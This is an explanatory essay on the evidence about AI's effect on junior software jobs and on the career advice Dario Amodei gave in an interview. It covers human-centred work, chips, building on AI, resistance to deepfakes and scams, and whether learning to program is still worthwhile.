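American software developers, like radiologists, have mostly kept their jobs so far, but employers have hired far fewer beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment each month using records from the payroll company ADP. Its October 2026 update shows that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The number of slightly older developers has fallen modestly, while the number of those older still has grown.

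The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare people of the same age across the groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

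The gap came from hiring. Resignations and dismissals became less common among young workers after 2022, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. People leave the under-26 group every year as they turn 26, so it shrinks if firms don't hire enough new graduates. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Workers under 26 initially held only about 7% of the jobs in the sample, so overall employment shows little of what happened to them.

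How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to classify occupations by how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work with it.

### Other ways of measuring the fall

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using LinkedIn résumés from more than 280,000 American companies. It counted a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9% relative to the other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. The fall was concentrated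 in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison predicts, and about one fewer junior left per quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80% of the earlier average. If that average includes the other firms, which are about a fifth of the adopters' size, the true percentage is much smaller. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that graduates of middle-ranking universities did worst, while the falls were smaller for graduates of the most and least prestigious universities.

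Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found weaker effects in March 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with people whose jobs barely appear in Claude's usage data. Unemployment hadn't clearly risen in the exposed group, though the method could miss a rise of less than about one percentage point. But 22- to 25-year-olds were starting exposed jobs at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. Older workers showed no such fall.

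The two findings are compatible. Graduates who have never had a job have no previous occupation to report, so the survey can't count them as unemployed programmers. Others may stay in a job they had hoped to leave, or go back to university.

Some researchers have found little sign that AI is affecting jobs. According to Anthropic, Gimbel and colleagues at Yale looked for an unusual shift in the mix of American occupations and didn't see one. This is weak evidence about beginners, because they make up so little of the workforce. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI is taking junior jobs. They found that early-career employment fell, but that firms adopting AI had mainly reorganised their work and not cut staff. If that holds elsewhere, AI may not have caused the fall in junior jobs, even though the two happened together.

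ADP's clients may also be unusual. The payroll sample contains few very small firms, so some of the missing beginners may have found work at startups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13% in the payroll sample but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two estimates were nearly the same, at 23% and 21%. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, so it matters less for programmers.

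### Programmers and developers in the official counts

The US government counts computer programmers, who mainly write code, separately from software developers, who also design it. If AI is taking over coding before the rest of software engineering, programmers should be losing jobs while developers keep theirs. The official projections for 2024 to 2034 fit that pattern. The figures for programmers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for developers come from O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, a Labor Department page that republishes the Bureau's numbers.

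| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected jobs gained or lost by 2034 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 121,200 | −7,200 | −6% |
| Software developers | 1,693,800 | +267,600 | +16% |

The Bureau has since become less optimistic about developers. In its August 2026 projections, republished by the site Wagedex, the number of developers grows by 17,470 a year from 1,717,800 in 2025, or about 10% by 2035. The Bureau also expects about 95,300 openings a year, 82% of them to replace people who leave the occupation. A graduate's chances therefore depend much more on whether firms fill those openings with beginners than on how fast the occupation grows.

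The split between the two occupations is poor evidence for Amodei's order, though. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, points out that the number of people with the title "computer programmer" has been falling for decades, since long before AI could write a usable program. Employers may also have given much the same job a new title. Renaming 7,200 programmers as developers would account for the whole projected loss of programmers, but less than 3% of the growth in developers. Even renaming every programmer in the country would account for less than half of that growth.

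In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, checked how different the jobs of developer and programmer are. They read people's descriptions of their own duties in a 2018 government survey and trained a computer to classify them. Many of the people officially classified as developers had simply written "write code" or "coding". Crane and Soto concluded that developers and programmers do very similar work, and counted both as coders.

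Estimates of the number of programmers vary by source. Crane and Soto's figures from the household survey imply about 455,000 programmers and 2.2 million developers in 2022, or fewer than five developers per programmer. The Bureau's figures for 2024 imply 14 developers per programmer. The number of programmers in America can't plausibly have fallen by nearly three-quarters in two years, so the two counts must separate programmers from developers differently.

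Some of the recent growth in developers may also be relabelling, with people changing title but doing the same work. Bessen reports a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His numbers are close to those from the household survey and probably come from it. But Crane and Soto's wider group of coders, which includes web developers and database administrators, has grown by only about 1% a year since ChatGPT appeared, compared with almost 5% before. That is roughly 200,000 extra jobs. If both figures are right, the other coding occupations shrank by about 200,000 while developers grew by 400,000.

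Bessen attributes the growth to demand. Software output per developer rose by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022, and has risen by 6% a year since then. Total output has grown faster still, at about 9.3% a year, so the industry has needed more people. This provides some of the evidence on demand that Amodei's argument about the last 5% lacked, although customers may have bought more software for reasons other than price. Bessen doesn't assume the growth will last. Textile employment also grew for decades as cloth got cheaper, until people had all the cloth they wanted.

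Age has been a better guide than job title to who is struggling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 2034 and the number of developers will grow. Yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data show a similar pattern in both occupations, with employment falling among the youngest workers and rising among older ones.

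### What else changed in 2022

ChatGPT came out at the end of a bad year for technology companies. Interest rates had started rising in March. Many companies had hired heavily when the pandemic moved life online, and customers were now going back to shops and offices. A new tax rule had made software development more expensive. Each of these gave firms a reason to stop recruiting, and payroll data don't show why a graduate wasn't hired.

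Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation had been to earlier changes in interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was still about 18%, and it kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that from 2015 to 2021, adopters hadn't cut junior jobs more than other firms when rates rose unexpectedly.

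Even so, non-AI causes probably explain the early part of the decline. In a February 2026 update described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024.

**Over-hiring.** Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in them had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of the boom. The other 17 took young people's relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a correction for over-hiring alone wouldn't explain.

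Crane and Soto tried to remove the effect of struggling industries. If a software company shrinks because customers are leaving, it should lose accountants and coders at roughly the same rate. So they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Since ChatGPT appeared, the gap between actual growth in coding jobs and growth in this benchmark has widened by about three percentage points a year compared with before. Over three years this adds up to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs, partly because many of these people would have found other work.

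With this method, a correction for overhiring can look like a shock specific to coders. If a company hired too many programmers in 2021 but the right number of accountants, it would later cut back only on programmers. Crane and Soto also found that employment in coder-heavy industries is about where it would be if its pre-pandemic growth had continued. When they made their definition of a coder about a quarter narrower or wider, around half of the results lost statistical significance.

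**Tax.** From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. A law signed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, starting with the 2025 tax year. Crane and Soto cite two studies of the 2022 change, only one of which found that firms cut research spending. Their own result also holds in industries with few coders, where the rule should have mattered less.

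Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the tax argument by leaving out all computer occupations and, separately, all technology firms. The gap barely changes. This is good evidence of a change in exposed occupations in general, but it tells us little about programmers, because the test excludes them. AI could have reduced the hiring of young customer service staff while taxes and interest rates caused most of the decline in jobs for young programmers.

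**Education and remote work.** The hardest problem for the AI explanation is that jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls from 18% to 9%. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, and exposure to AI makes much less difference.

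AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Or something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Remote work on its own matters little in the payroll data. But Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms that gave up their offices may have preferred people who already knew the job.

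### Too early for coding agents

The gap for young workers was already 15% in July 2025, five months after Anthropic released Claude Code, and grew by only four percentage points over the next year. Coding agents therefore can't have caused most of it. If AI did, the cause was earlier chatbots and code-completion tools, or managers' expectations of what would come next.

Hosseini and Lichtinger favour the explanation that firms acted on what they expected AI to do, because junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A manager who thinks AI will soon do a beginner's work can avoid later redundancies by not hiring beginners. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test the idea directly, but they note that the fall could prove temporary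 if firms have overestimated AI. Forecasts such as Amodei's may contribute to the fall, since an employer who hears that coding is going away has a reason to stop recruiting coders in advance.

Some employers have openly blamed AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2023 Reuters report that IBM would pause hiring because it planned to replace 7,800 jobs with AI. They also cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But the survey was a poor guide to what firms did, since payroll records and résumés both show young people leaving their jobs less often than before. Companies also have a motive to blame AI, because it sounds better to investors than admitting that they hired too many people in 2021.

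### Offshoring and the Indian graduate

A job disappears from American payroll data whether it moves from Texas to Bangalore or Claude takes it over. The two causes would have opposite consequences for Kamath's listeners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern among young people in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Employers can't easily send that work abroad, so offshoring is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But programming is among the easiest work to send abroad, so offshoring could still explain much of what has happened to programmers.

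Crane and Soto's method can't rule this out either. They tested it on older cases, including data entry clerks, whose numbers in the US began to fall in the 1990s. It correctly showed that the decline was specific to the clerks, not to the industries that employed them. But Crane and Soto suggest offshoring as one possible cause, so a similar result for coders today could also mean that the work has gone overseas.

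The closest American equivalent to India's IT services companies is computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors that write and run software for clients. It employs about a third of American coders. Its workforce grew by 3.3% a year before the pandemic and 3.9% a year during it, but has shrunk by about 1.3% a year since ChatGPT came out. If clients now need fewer contractors because of AI, Indian companies that sell the same service face the same pressure, but if clients have switched to cheaper suppliers abroad, Indian companies may have gained the work. Crane and Soto list the vulnerability of offshore suppliers among the questions they can't answer.

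An IT services company that charges by the hour earns less when AI shortens a job, unless its clients order more work. It could respond by hiring fewer beginners, even while its total business grows.

### Who trains the next engineers?

A junior programmer's job has long been partly an exchange in which the employer gets routine code for a modest salary and the junior learns how real systems work. Suppose the clinic asks a new graduate to fix the fault in its appointment reminders. She might take three days to find the line that needs changing, but by then she knows why the system keeps old appointments on the list, and she will remember it when somebody proposes a redesign. If an agent corrects the line in ten minutes, the clinic saves three days' pay, but nobody learns why the old appointments are there.

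Firms that adopt AI could give their junior staff harder work instead. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of this by matching job advertisements to a standard list of tasks. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior ones. Tasks that seniors used to do didn't start appearing in the junior advertisements. Juniors weren't promoted much faster either. About 0.8% of them were promoted each quarter before AI, and the rate at adopters rose by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

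Experiments suggest that AI helps beginners more than experts with a given task, which could make juniors better value to employers. But a firm can use that gain either to give juniors more ambitious work or to have fewer of them do the same work, and the employment figures seem to fit the second better.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can write down and teach, but complements knowledge they gain through practice. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely more on practice. But people first have to work in junior jobs to get this experience.

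A shortage of experienced engineers would take years to appear. Imagine an industry with 1,000 of them, 50 of whom leave each year. It hires 100 beginners a year, and half become experienced engineers after five years, which replaces those who leave. Now suppose it cuts hiring by a fifth. For five years the number of experienced engineers stays the same, and the firms save money. After that, only 40 people a year become experienced while 50 leave, and five years later the industry is 50 engineers short. It can't fix this quickly, because the beginners it hires then will need another five years to become experienced.

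No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A company that trains a beginner pays her while she is still learning, and a competitor can then hire her away with a higher salary. It makes sense for each firm to leave the training to others, especially if an agent will do the routine work in the meantime.

Whether the shortage would matter depends on how soon AI can do the rest of the job. On the schedule Amodei gave Patel, models will do all of it by early 2028, before the beginners firms turned away in 2023 would have had five years' experience, so employers would never miss them. If that takes until the late 2030s, firms will still need engineers who can tell whether an agent's design will hold up, but the people who would have been learning that in the mid-2020s will have gone into other work.

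## The work and skills Amodei recommended

Amodei recommended human-centred work three times in his answers about careers, more often than anything else. He explained it only as tasks that involve relating to people, which could mean several things. Dealing with people may be most of what the worker does all day. Customers may want a person even when a machine would do as well. Or the worker may be valuable for knowing the right people and how their institutions work, which is what Amodei said would help India's IT services companies. The answers vary a lot between jobs:

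| Job | Is the work mostly dealing with people? | Do customers want a human? | Do relationships and inside knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Partly, along with lifting, injecting and watching for trouble | Usually, above all when frightened | Somewhat, such as knowing which doctor to ring at night |
| Call-centre agent | Almost entirely | Mainly when something has gone wrong | Hardly, since callers get whoever is free |
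| Teacher | Mostly | Yes, at least for young children | Yes, after some months with a class |
| Consultant | Partly, along with analysis | Often, because clients want somebody to answer for the advice | Very much, but they take years to build up |

Call-centre agents talk to people all day, yet official projections show their occupation shrinking. A student who chose a job because it consists of talking to people could therefore choose very badly. Nurses are better placed, partly because their job also includes physical work, such as turning patients over in bed.

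Consultants' relationships with clients are valuable, but students can't get them from a course. Graduates usually build them by spending several years preparing research and slides for a senior colleague who knows the clients, and AI can now do much of that research. Junior programmers face the same problem.

### Can an agent keep up a relationship?

Kamath objected that agents might come to maintain most business relationships. According to The Singju Post, Amodei replied that any chain of companies ends with consumers, so somebody has to deal with people eventually. But Kamath was asking who will serve those consumers, and that could be an agent. Amodei also cited radiologists, but they spend much less time with patients than he thought.

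He then conceded that AI may eventually surpass most people even in the human touch, and an example he had given Kamath earlier suggests why. One of Anthropic's co-founders had asked Claude to comment on a diary of his thoughts and fears. Claude suggested other fears he might have but hadn't written down, much as a counsellor would, and was mostly right. Amodei called this eerie, and said that a model with such insight into someone could help or exploit them.

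Experiments on empathy support Kamath, at least for written replies. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 studies that compared ChatGPT's answers to patients with those of health staff. Raters scored ChatGPT roughly two points higher for empathy on a ten-point scale. In one reviewed study the staff were reception nurses, and in another they were officers who answer patients' complaints, a job similar to a call-centre agent's. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models.

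The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the staff. Several studies took their questions from Reddit, where professionals answer strangers for free. In one study, ChatGPT's full answers clearly beat those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers didn't, so raters may have been partly rewarding length. Dermatologists came out ahead in both studies that tested them. Howcroft and colleagues also point out that the raters were mostly judging replies to other people, and only as text, without a face or a tone of voice.

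A later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reached a similar conclusion from eight studies, though it included some of the same experiments. In one study, 64 patients rated answers to real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors 2.70.

Sympathetic writing already looks like a poor skill to build a career on, though none of this evidence covers comforting someone in person, as a nurse does with a frightened patient.

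### Whether people want a human

People may still prefer a person even if AI seems kinder. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. As Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and respondents generally considered these friendships their strongest.

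Opinions of AI companions differed widely between countries. Among people who had one, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common.

Young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say their findings can't show whether AI companions made them lonelier, lonely people were more likely to try one, or something else caused both. Following the same people over time helps answer this question. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for 12 months. Talking to chatbots didn't make them less lonely.

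That seems to leave work for people to do, but not necessarily paid work. The polling firm Ipsos BVA asked 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland whom they found it easy to talk to about mental health and personal issues. According to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 68% said friends, 61% said parents and 51% said a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. So more of these young people found it easy to talk to friends and parents than to a chatbot, but fewer found it easy to talk to paid professionals.

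A psychologist may be hard to talk to because she asks the right questions, so an easier conversation isn't necessarily more helpful. But a young person who never books an appointment won't find that out, and the psychologist won't earn the fee.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of Americans who use AI companions, in which 59% said they would rather talk with friends or family. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, more said that chatbots hurt people who use them for support with loneliness than said that they help. This disapproval could lead to rules that protect counsellors' jobs, as rules seem to protect some radiologists' jobs.

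Otherwise, a preference for humans protects a job only if somebody will pay for it. A caller who wants a refund may like talking to a person, but probably wouldn't give up part of the refund to do so. A school, though, needs a responsible adult in a room of six-year-olds no matter how good the teaching software gets, so it can't save the teacher's whole salary.

### What employers pay for people skills

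For decades before chatbots, the job market had been moving in the direction Amodei recommends. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs that involved much mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also compared two generations of workers and found that the job market rewarded social skills much more in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s.

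His explanation is that people with good social skills need less time to coordinate, so their teams can gain from dividing up the work. Suppose two colleagues each have to write a report and build a spreadsheet, and one is two hours faster at reports while the other is two hours faster at spreadsheets. If the first writes both reports and the second builds both spreadsheets, they save four hours between them. But if they spend five hours agreeing on what they need and clearing up misunderstandings, they would have done better to work alone.

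The explanation depends on the colleagues being people. If one engineer with a dozen agents replaces a team of five, there is less need to help people work together. Giving agents clear instructions may use some of the same skill, but Deming's figures end ten years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether employers will pay as much for it.

Deming found the strongest growth in jobs that need both mathematics and social skills. This supports one of Amodei's less noticed suggestions, to combine human-centred work with analytical skills, more than it supports advice to pursue human-centred work alone.

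More recent figures show that young Americans' employment has kept growing in the occupations less exposed to AI, which include much hands-on care, but some of that work pays poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in 2024 at $34,900 a year for home health and personal care aides and $93,600 for registered nurses, although both work with sick people. Nurses are paid more, largely because their job requires training and a licence, which limits how many people can do it. A student who wants both human contact and a good income therefore has reason to check what else a job requires.

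### The physical world and chips

Amodei told Kamath that AI models "have not done a lot in the physical world". He expects robotics to arrive at some point, but considers it separate from what is happening with AI now. For now, then, an electrician or a physiotherapist has an advantage over somebody who works entirely on a screen.

Amodei also gave a reason why that advantage might not last. Building robots is a skill, he said, so AI may make people better at it. If he is right about AI taking over engineering, it would also speed up the development of robots that can do electricians' work. Those robots would still have to be manufactured, paid for and certified as safe, which takes longer than copying a program. But a student who chose physical work over software would still be exposed to AI's progress in engineering.

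His one specific suggestion was semiconductors, or chips. Designers work out the circuits on a computer, and their employers usually ask for a degree in electronics or electrical engineering, often a master's. Fabrication plants print those circuits onto silicon wafers. They hire engineers from fields such as materials, chemistry and mechanical engineering, and technicians to keep the equipment running. Assembly and test plants cut up the wafers, then package and check the chips. A technical diploma can be enough for many jobs there.

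India's strength in the chip industry has long been design, much of it for foreign companies. Design fits Kamath's wish to avoid a physical interface, but it is also the part of the industry most like coding. Designers describe circuits in specialised programming languages and test them in simulation before anyone makes a chip, so an AI company can train models on much of the work by trial and error.

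Chip manufacturing fits Amodei's reasoning about the physical world better, but it offers far fewer jobs than software. Micron said in 2023 that its assembly and test plant at Sanand, in Gujarat, would create up to 5,000 direct jobs over several years. In 2024 the Tata group and the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip began building a fabrication plant at Dholera, in the same state. A dozen plants the size of Sanand would employ up to 60,000 people, little more than 1% of the more than five million who work in India's technology industry.

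The suggestion is also more useful at 18 than at 25. A school-leaver can choose electronics over computer science at no extra cost, but Kamath's hypothetical 25-year-old might have to go back to university.

### Building on AI without being a wrapper

Amodei advised founders not to build wrappers, which are products that add little more than some instructions and an interface to somebody else's AI model. An app that passes patients' health questions to Claude with a paragraph of guidance on tone would be a wrapper. A competitor could copy it in a weekend, and the next version of Claude might answer just as well without the guidance. A service that lets patients rebook at 300 clinics is much harder to copy, even if it uses the same model, because a competitor would have to learn how each clinic's old appointment system behaves.

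Investors call an obstacle to competitors a moat. Kamath doubted that a founder in Bangalore could keep one. He asked what would stop Anthropic from making a better version of a successful application built on Claude and taking the revenue. He said his friends at Harvey, a legal AI company that built on OpenAI's models, had the same worry about OpenAI. Amodei advised founders to choose work that would be inefficient for Anthropic to do, such as biology research or financial compliance.

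He acknowledged limits to this reassurance. Anthropic won't promise never to build its own products, and he named Claude Code as a case where it had become a strong competitor. Finance was an odd choice of a safe field, because he had told Kamath earlier in the interview that Anthropic already offers a version of Claude optimised for financial services. Anthropic isn't a compliance firm, but a founder in that field would be selling to some of the same customers as Anthropic, their own supplier.

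Kamath wondered whether founders could protect themselves by using open models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argued that customers care far more about quality than price, and compared the choice to hiring either the best programmer in the world or the 10,000th best. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells the more expensive option. For the 300 clinics, a cheaper model that reads appointment requests correctly may be good enough, and a founder who can switch suppliers is in a better position when prices change.

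Amodei sees frequent new models as opportunities, but they also make some products obsolete. A company that sells a fix for a weakness in today's models can become unnecessary when the next one comes out.

Building on AI also means making software, which Amodei expects AI to do from start to finish. If he is right, the founder of the rebooking service will contribute her knowledge of clinics but little code. A student can gain that knowledge by working in a clinic for a year, and other students following the same advice are unlikely to pick the same one.

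When Kamath later asked where he would invest, Amodei declined to name a company but said AI was about to drive a renaissance in biotech, a field he hadn't mentioned in his career advice. He was optimistic about medicines that scientists can adjust piece by piece, such as peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), and about treatments made from a patient's own cells. Biotech is closer than nursing to the "capitalistic win" Kamath wanted, but it could make investors rich without hiring many graduates, especially if AI does much of the research.

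### Critical thinking as not being fooled

Amodei used "critical thinking" mainly to mean not falling for fakes and scams. Universities usually use the term more broadly, to mean the ability to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. Someone who is excellent at that can still send money to a scammer who fakes their daughter's voice on the phone.

Checking an AI's work takes a different skill from spotting fake images. An engineer reviewing an agent's code already knows that a machine wrote it and needs to find out whether it is right. When GPT-6 Astra mistook missing answers for a discovery in an experiment at Epoch, the reviewer needed experience of what goes wrong in such experiments.

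In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reasoners are better at spotting fakes. They measured analytical thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if Mark and Adam are 28 years old in total and Mark is 20 years older than Adam, how old is Adam? Many people say eight, but the answer is four. Among 2,203 students who looked at photographs of faces, the good puzzle-solvers were no better than the others at telling real from fake, and the students as a whole did barely better than chance. Among another 1,901 who watched videos, the good puzzle-solvers did only very slightly better than the others.

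Software wasn't a dependable substitute. One program classified 97% of the faces correctly, but the better of two programs for videos got only 49% right, compared with 63% for people.

Most other research also finds that people are poor at this. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 51 experiments with 13,197 participants, who were right 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In experiments designed to improve people's performance, the figure was 62.2%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of text, images and voices, and found text the hardest to judge. Professional experience didn't seem to help much. When 21 security professionals judged phishing material, which scammers use to steal passwords, they were right 57% of the time.

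Video used to be easier to judge, but that is changing. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short silent clips, half of them real and half AI-generated. The viewers were right 60% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time with clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. The averages imply that they chose "AI" for about 47% of clips, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that viewers lean towards assuming a clip is fake. However, viewers did take real nature scenes for AI slightly more often than not. Somebody who responds to fakes by doubting everything will mistake real clips for AI more often.

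One exception to these poor scores is *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which 1,664 people judged portraits in an online test with an average accuracy of 85%. The test may have been easier than that suggests. Two-thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-made, so a person who always answered "AI" could have scored about 67%, if the pictures each person saw matched the pool. The fakes also came from models available in July 2025. Still, 85% is far above the usual result, and people who had more contact with AI did somewhat better. Among those using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each year of age, so Kamath's listeners may do better than their parents.

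### Suspicion at the right moment

Participants in all of these tests are warned that some of the material may be fake, but a scammer's targets aren't. In a small experiment Ramos describes, with only 21 women, those who knew beforehand that they might be chatting with an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

The same problem occurs with voices. People can often tell a synthetic voice from a real one when researchers ask them to. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners in one study mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. A parent who gets an urgent call is thinking about their child's safety and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic.

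Hanging up and calling the child back on a known number works however good the voice clone is. Similarly, an accounts clerk who always confirms new bank details on an invoice by phone doesn't need to be good at spotting fakes, and an employer can teach the rule in five minutes. If this is what Amodei meant by street smarts, his advice is more practical than the detection studies suggest, though it is more a habit than a way of thinking.

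Teaching critical thinking in the broader sense works, but not very well. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises education research, reports on a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues that found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Combining discussion, practical problems and mentoring worked best, with an effect of 0.57, which would move the same student to about the 72nd percentile. Higgins, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the implementation of thinking skills approaches*, looked at 29 studies of programmes for school pupils. They couldn't tell how much of the benefit came from the programmes' content and how much from the accompanying changes in teaching.

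Students also struggle to apply what they learn to a new subject. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, describes a classic experiment in which researchers asked participants how a doctor could use a ray to destroy a tumour without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had just read an analogous story about rebels attacking a fortress, but they still couldn't solve the problem. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, nearly everyone solved it. They had the method but didn't think to use it, much like a parent who knows about voice cloning and still believes a call from a cloned voice.

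Learning & the Brain's *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking* describes a more recent study with similar results. College students who chose to take a course on reasoning errors were better at spotting four of the errors for at least 16 months, but no better at spotting a fifth, the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely). The test problems were also very similar in structure to those from class. So a student who wants to judge medical claims should probably practise on medical claims, and an engineer who wants to catch an agent's mistakes should probably practise on code.

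### A financial win in the next decade

Nursing and chip manufacturing both fail to meet Kamath's condition that the work have no physical interface, and much other care work pays too little to count as a financial win. Being hard to scam protects money people have already earned. Building on AI fits the question best but is also the riskiest option, because a founder can choose a good problem, avoid making a wrapper and still fail.

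Amodei also gave the same advice to a very large audience. Suppose a region has jobs for 1,000 new counsellors a year and 1,000 people qualify. If a popular podcast persuades another 500 to train, a third of the new counsellors won't find work unless pay falls far enough for clinics to hire more of them. They won't find out until they finish training, several years after listening. Some programmers who lose their jobs to AI will compete for the same posts.

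This weakens Amodei's argument that human skills will become more valuable as software gets easier to write, because people can charge a high price for a skill only while few others have it. Long training and licences limit how many people can enter some professions, but call centre work has no such barrier.

Amodei's advice about scams still works when many people follow it. Someone who always calls back loses nothing when others do too, and if enough people do, scammers will make less money from cloned voices.

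## Whether it is still worth learning to program

Programming isn't among the things Amodei recommended, but people learn it for at least three reasons, and the two stages of his forecast affect those reasons differently:

| Reason to learn | If AI takes over coding | If AI does software engineering end to end |
|---|---|---|
| To earn a living by writing code | Mostly disappears | Disappears |
| To direct AI that writes code and check its work | Matters more | Mostly disappears |
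| To learn to think precisely | Still holds | Still holds |

The clinic's 24-hour rule shows how programming can teach someone to think precisely. A student who writes the code herself has to decide what happens at exactly 24 hours, and whether the limit applies when the clinic asks to move the appointment. If an agent writes it, she may never notice either question. Programming can still teach this if Amodei's forecast is right, but a student can miss out on it by handing her exercises to AI.

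Amodei told Kamath why he still does sums in his head. According to The Singju Post, he wants to be able to think "if each user paid this amount, then the revenue would be that" without stopping to use a calculator. Someone who can program might similarly notice during a meeting that a proposed feature needs data the company doesn't collect. But companies no longer employ rooms full of people to do arithmetic, so his example is a good argument for learning to program as an aid to thought but a weak one for learning it as a way to earn a living.

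### Anthropic's experiment on learning with AI

When Amodei mentioned Anthropic's studies of deskilling (losing skills through careless use of AI), he was apparently referring to an experiment released less than four weeks earlier. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of Python code for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

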